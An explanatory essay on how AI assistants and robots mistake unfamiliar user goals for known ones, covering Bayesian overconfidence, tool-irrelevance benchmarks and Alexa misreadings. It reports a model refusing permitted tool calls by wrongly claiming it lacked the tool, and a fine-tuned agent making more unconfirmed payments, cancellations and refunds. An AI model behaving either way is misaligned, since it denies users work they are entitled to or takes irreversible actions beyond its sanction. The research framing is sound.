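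The clusters were poor, however. NMI was never above 0.8% and ARI was about zero. Pisante and Formentin attribute this to the system's caution, which leaves many new requests unassigned, but caution alone would not lower the scores that far. If the system had found 10 of 50 equally common new intents perfectly and put everything else in one cluster, NMI would be 39%. The purest clusters were 91–97% one intent, but others were as low as 19%, and an assistant that adopted those automatically would have intents that mix different kinds of request. The system can often detect that a request is new, but a person still has to work out what the user wants.

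RAILS avoids retraining because its labels are text, but it never splits, renames or retires a label in its pool, so a topic that was too broad in the first week stays too broad until someone corrects it. Developers who add an intent to a prompted model's list also avoid retraining, but a longer list can lower recall on out-of-scope requests, so they should repeat their out-of-scope tests.

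## What happens when an unfamiliar goal is read as a known one

Adding an intent does nothing for the people whose requests the assistant has already mistaken for something else. The case for worrying about these mistakes has five steps:

1. The list of goals an assistant can recognize is incomplete, because its developers can't anticipate everything people will ask for.
2. The assistant divides all its belief among the goals on the list.
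3. One of those goals can therefore look almost certain while explaining the request badly, as long as the others explain it worse.
4. The assistant acts on that goal.
5. Its log records a recognized request, high confidence and a completed action, exactly as it would for a real success.

The second step applies to any closed-set classifier, since softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the known intents. The third follows by arithmetic. The last two depend on the assistant's design, and an assistant that checks with the user before acting may never reach them.

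### A 95% belief in a goal that fits badly

Suppose an assistant knows two goals, paying a bill and checking a balance, and considers them equally likely. A customer writes "the water company has taken my payment twice". Of the people who want to pay a bill, 2% mention a payment already taken. Of those who want their balance, 0.1% do. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{pay} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.001} = 0.95$$

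The 95% depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, 20 to 1, so it would be the same if both were a thousand times smaller. The denominator, 0.0105, is the sign of trouble, because it means that only about one customer in 100 with a listed goal would send such a message. Bayes' rule divides by that number, so the result doesn't show how small it is.

More evidence of the same kind makes the problem worse. If the customer adds "I already paid it last week", and this message is independent of the first and has the same likelihoods, belief in the payment goal rises to 99.8%.

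Now give 5% of the prior to "something else", and suppose that 30% of customers with an unlisted goal would send such a message.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of each message | Belief after one message | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | 47.5% | 2% | 38% | 4% |
| Check a balance | 47.5% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Something else | 5% | 30% | 60% | 96% |

The second message now lowers belief in the payment goal instead of raising it. But the result depends on the numbers in the last row, which developers have to choose, usually without examples. If the 30% were 3%, belief in the payment goal after one message would be 83%.

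Without that row, the assistant may pay the bill a third time and log a completed payment at 95% confidence. This mistake raises the team's recognition and completion rates, whereas a rejection would have lowered them, so a team that compared two versions on these measures could choose the one that misreads more requests. If the team also trained on its logged successes, the complaint would become a training example of a request to pay a bill. To find the error, someone would have to connect the log with a later complaint or refund, or read a sample of the accepted requests.

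### Robots that lack the right objective

Robotics researchers call this problem hypothesis-space misspecification. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns what a person wants when the person guides it through a task or pushes it while it works. The robot describes each possible objective by a set of weights *θ* on features *Φ*, such as how close a cup stays to the table. If the person cares about something that has no feature, no set of weights is right. A full probability distribution over the weights doesn't help, because it only shows how likely each available objective is relative to the others.

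Their solution uses a number, *β*, from a standard model of how people choose a path *x*:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot \Phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot \Phi(x')}}$$

The product *θ* · *Φ*(*x*) is the cost of the path. With a high *β*, people nearly always choose low-cost paths, and with a *β* of zero they choose at random. Earlier methods fixed *β* in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights. A high *β* fits best when some objective explains the demonstration well, and a low *β* fits best when none does, because the path then looks random under every set of weights. If the best *β* is below a threshold for every objective, the robot can stop and ask. If *β* is zero, the demonstration is equally likely under all objectives, so it doesn't change the robot's beliefs.

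Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right objective |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
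| The same, sitting or standing in a different place | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence in avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | One demonstration could be unclear, but all 12 together gave the right objective |

In the third row, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot became confident in the wrong objective, and estimating *β* didn't help because that objective fit the path. Other people's paths passed near the laptop and gave low confidence, so combining all 12 reduced the error but didn't remove it. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where a demonstration of a known goal could look like noise because people lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's ideal path dropped straight to the table.

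For pushes, the robot needs a faster method. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to bring a cup closer to the table, so the person probably had some other purpose. The robot then updates its weights by

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,w\,(\Phi_{\text{new}} - \Phi_{\text{old}})$$

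where *Φ*<sub>old</sub> and *Φ*<sub>new</sub> are the feature values before and after the push, *α* is the step size, and *w* is the estimated probability that the known features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect set *w* to 1 and learned from every push.

In a user study with 12 participants, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and did no worse when the robot had the relevant feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task as they wanted. Detecting that a correction fits the robot's existing features poorly keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it can't add the missing feature.

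### What carries over to language

The same kind of inference applies to language, but fit is harder to measure. The robot has a model of how likely each path is under each objective. An ordinary intent classifier maps words directly to intents without estimating how likely the words were, so it has nothing equivalent to *β*. A language model can estimate a sentence's probability, but a low probability may only reflect unusual wording, as in the earlier request about "dosh".

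The laptop example applies more directly. Avoiding a laptop can produce the same path as avoiding a person, and a request to dispute a bill can use many of the same words as a request to pay one. Any measure of fit will therefore be least useful for near OOS requests, which are the easiest to mistake for a known goal.

Bobu and colleagues also warn that a poor fit is harder to detect when the robot can represent more objectives, because one of them usually fits any single input. Ruling them all out may take many varied inputs. A large language model can represent far more goals than the robot, so it may find a plausible reading of almost any request. But a customer can correct the model by naming the missing goal, as in "no, I want one of the payments back", whereas a person pushing a robot arm can only push again.

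### When no tool fits

Agents that call tools face the same choice when none of their tools can do what the user wants. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark with an irrelevance category, in which the right response is to call no function. One item, reproduced in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), asks for the area of a triangle with a 10-metre base and a 5-metre height. The only function offered calculates body mass index from weight and height. A model that entered the base as the weight would get 0.4 instead of the correct area, 25 square metres.

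*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores in this category of 80.2% for leading models and 62.5% for open ones. In the leaderboard's April 2026 results, as copied in LLM Reference's *BFCL*, GPT-5.2 scored 79.4% and the much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 89.1%. GPT-5 nano may have been more inclined to call nothing, since it scored 68.0% on the benchmark's standard tests of correct calls, against 81.9% for GPT-5.2. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, the small model Phi-4-mini scored 100% on irrelevance because the benchmark's software couldn't find a valid call in any of its answers. A more lenient reading of the same answers gave 87.5%.

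These models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models is Marín's ticket test. When the right queue was missing, models usually picked a wrong one, probably in part because the queues were poorly defined.

Three fine-tuned models in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) did much better on the Berkeley test, making a wrong call on 6, 11 and 17 of the 240 items. In every error, the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. One model answered a question about traffic laws in Texas by calling a function that searches for lawsuits.

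*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) focuses on close mismatches between requests and tools. In one example, a user asks for students' grades, but the only tool retrieves student records. The model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong because the questions need a tool. GPT-4o, now an old model, had an F1 of only 61.3%, although it scored 83.8% on the Berkeley irrelevance test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since *When2Call* also checks what a model does instead of calling a tool.

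The 2026 study *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* identifies matching parameters as one cause of these errors. Liu and colleagues paired requests with tools that had the right parameters but the wrong purpose. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. Five open models called the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, compared with less than 0.2% when the tools were chosen at random. With four more matching parameters, the highest rate reached 90.4%.

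To test whether the tool's parameters were responsible, the researchers replaced one with a parameter that the request didn't mention. The error rate of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 53% to 23%. A model seems more likely to choose a tool when the request fills every field, even if the tool can't do the job. Telling the same model to point out when no tool was usable cut its error rate only from 30% to 20% on the basic test. Letting a 14-billion-parameter model reason before answering cut its error rate from 51% to 29%. Most of these tools only look something up, so the study shows how easily a model picks the wrong tool, but not how much harm that causes.

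### Misreadings by deployed assistants

In 2018, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa mistook speech that wasn't meant for it for a command it knew. Users reported that March that their devices were laughing for no apparent reason. Amazon said that Alexa sometimes mistakenly heard the command "Alexa, laugh". The company replaced that command with a longer question, which other speech was less likely to resemble, and had Alexa say that it could laugh before laughing.

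In May, a family in Portland, Oregon, learned that their device had recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to Amazon, the device woke when it detected a word that sounded like "Alexa", then interpreted part of the conversation as a request to send a message. It asked who should receive the message and matched the background talk to a name in the contact list. It then asked for confirmation and interpreted the talk as agreement.

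At each step, the assistant expected a particular kind of answer and found one in speech that contained none. The confirmation question offered little protection because the assistant could mishear the reply just as it had misheard the original request. The family found out only because the recipient phoned them.

A real customer's question in HINT3 about delivery during lockdown is closer to the case of an unfamiliar goal. However, the four commercial platforms misclassified it in a later test, so their errors don't show what the shop's chatbot told the customer.

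### Assistants without a list

The argument is weaker for a general assistant, which has no explicit list of goals. A language model can correctly interpret a customer's request for the return of a duplicate payment even if no developer anticipated it, and can explain without a scripted reply that it can't arrange a refund. The first two steps of the argument may fail for assistants that only hold conversations and take no other action. These assistants can still misinterpret a request, but not because the right goal was missing from a list.

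The assistant is again limited to a list when it acts, because it can act only through the tools it has. A model may understand the complaint and still call the payment tool, just as the models in the PlayStation example made their error even though the input contained the word "PlayStation". The error is then in matching the goal to an action. Developers can check for that separately, for instance by having the model state the user's goal before it sees the tools, although none of these studies tests this check.

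### Cheap mistakes and costly refusals

Many misreadings do little harm. A user who asks about a due date and hears a balance loses a few seconds and can ask again. Refusing too often can do more harm, especially since most of the requests the smartwatch assistant rejected in the earlier study were ones it supported.

Training a model to decline can also make it decline requests it should handle. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on public examples that included stock refusals failed to make a tool call on 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one. In 255 of those cases, it responded that it didn't have the tool it had just been given. Ross and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. When they added examples of declining to a small model's ordinary training, its accuracy on requests that needed a call fell from 57.9% to 51.7%.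 This trade-off isn't inevitable, since training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of good and bad responses instead raised its irrelevance score from 36.3% to 78.1% without reducing its accuracy on requests that needed a call.

How much weight these objections deserve depends on what the assistant is about to do. The study of small agents sorts tools by their consequences. Some tools only calculate or read information, others make changes that can be corrected later, and "destructive" ones do things that can't be undone. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it.

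| Kind of action | Are misreadings cheap? | Does refusing do more harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | Yes, if the user can tell that the answer is wrong | Usually |
| Making a change that can be corrected, such as moving a meeting | Only if someone notices in time | Sometimes |
| Deleting, paying or sending | No | Only if delay is also harmful |

A mistake can be corrected only if someone notices it. If an assistant changes the delivery address on the wrong order, the change is easy to reverse until the parcel leaves, but nothing in the log would prompt anyone to check. Delay can also do irreversible harm. A customer whose card has been stolen may lose money while the assistant asks questions, whereas blocking a card by mistake usually causes its owner some inconvenience. The assistant should therefore block a card on weaker evidence than it needs to make a payment.

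The water-bill example shows how the stakes interact with false certainty. Suppose the assistant can carry out the payment goal in three ways, each with an invented penalty for error, measured relative to the penalty for one unnecessary question. Chow's rule turns each penalty into a confidence threshold. The last two columns show what the assistant does after one message and after two.

| Way of carrying out the goal | Cost if wrong | Threshold | Listed goals only (95%, then 99.8%) | With "something else" (38%, then 4%) |
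|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a payment form for the user to submit | 1.25 | 20% | Act, act | Act, ask |
| Schedule a payment that the user can cancel | 5 | 80% | Act, act | Ask, ask |
| Pay at once | 50 | 98% | Ask, act | Ask, ask |

After one message, the incomplete list of goals doesn't affect the least risky action or the riskiest one, because opening a form is reasonable even at 38% confidence and the 98% threshold already prevents the assistant from paying a bill. After the second message, the assistant's confidence, calculated over only the listed goals, passes 98%, and it pays a bill that the customer has just complained about paying twice. A strict threshold is therefore not enough to protect an irreversible action when the confidence calculation ignores unlisted goals.

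Developers could require confirmation before every irreversible action, however confident the model is. But learning when to decline doesn't teach a model to ask for confirmation. The study of small agents added training examples in which a tool matched the topic of a request but couldn't do what the user wanted. The model's score on the Berkeley irrelevance test rose from 75.0% to 89.6%, but on 547 tasks in an unfamiliar online shop, the number of payments, cancellations and refunds it made without confirmation also rose, from 24 to 64. The original model, before any of this training, had made 7.

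Those results come from simulated tasks and a single small model, but they suggest that the software should enforce confirmation instead of relying on the model to generate the request. The confirmation also has to state what will happen in terms the user can check. A customer who has already paid twice would notice the problem if the prompt were "Pay the water company £40 now?", but would probably say yes to "Shall I sort out your water bill?"
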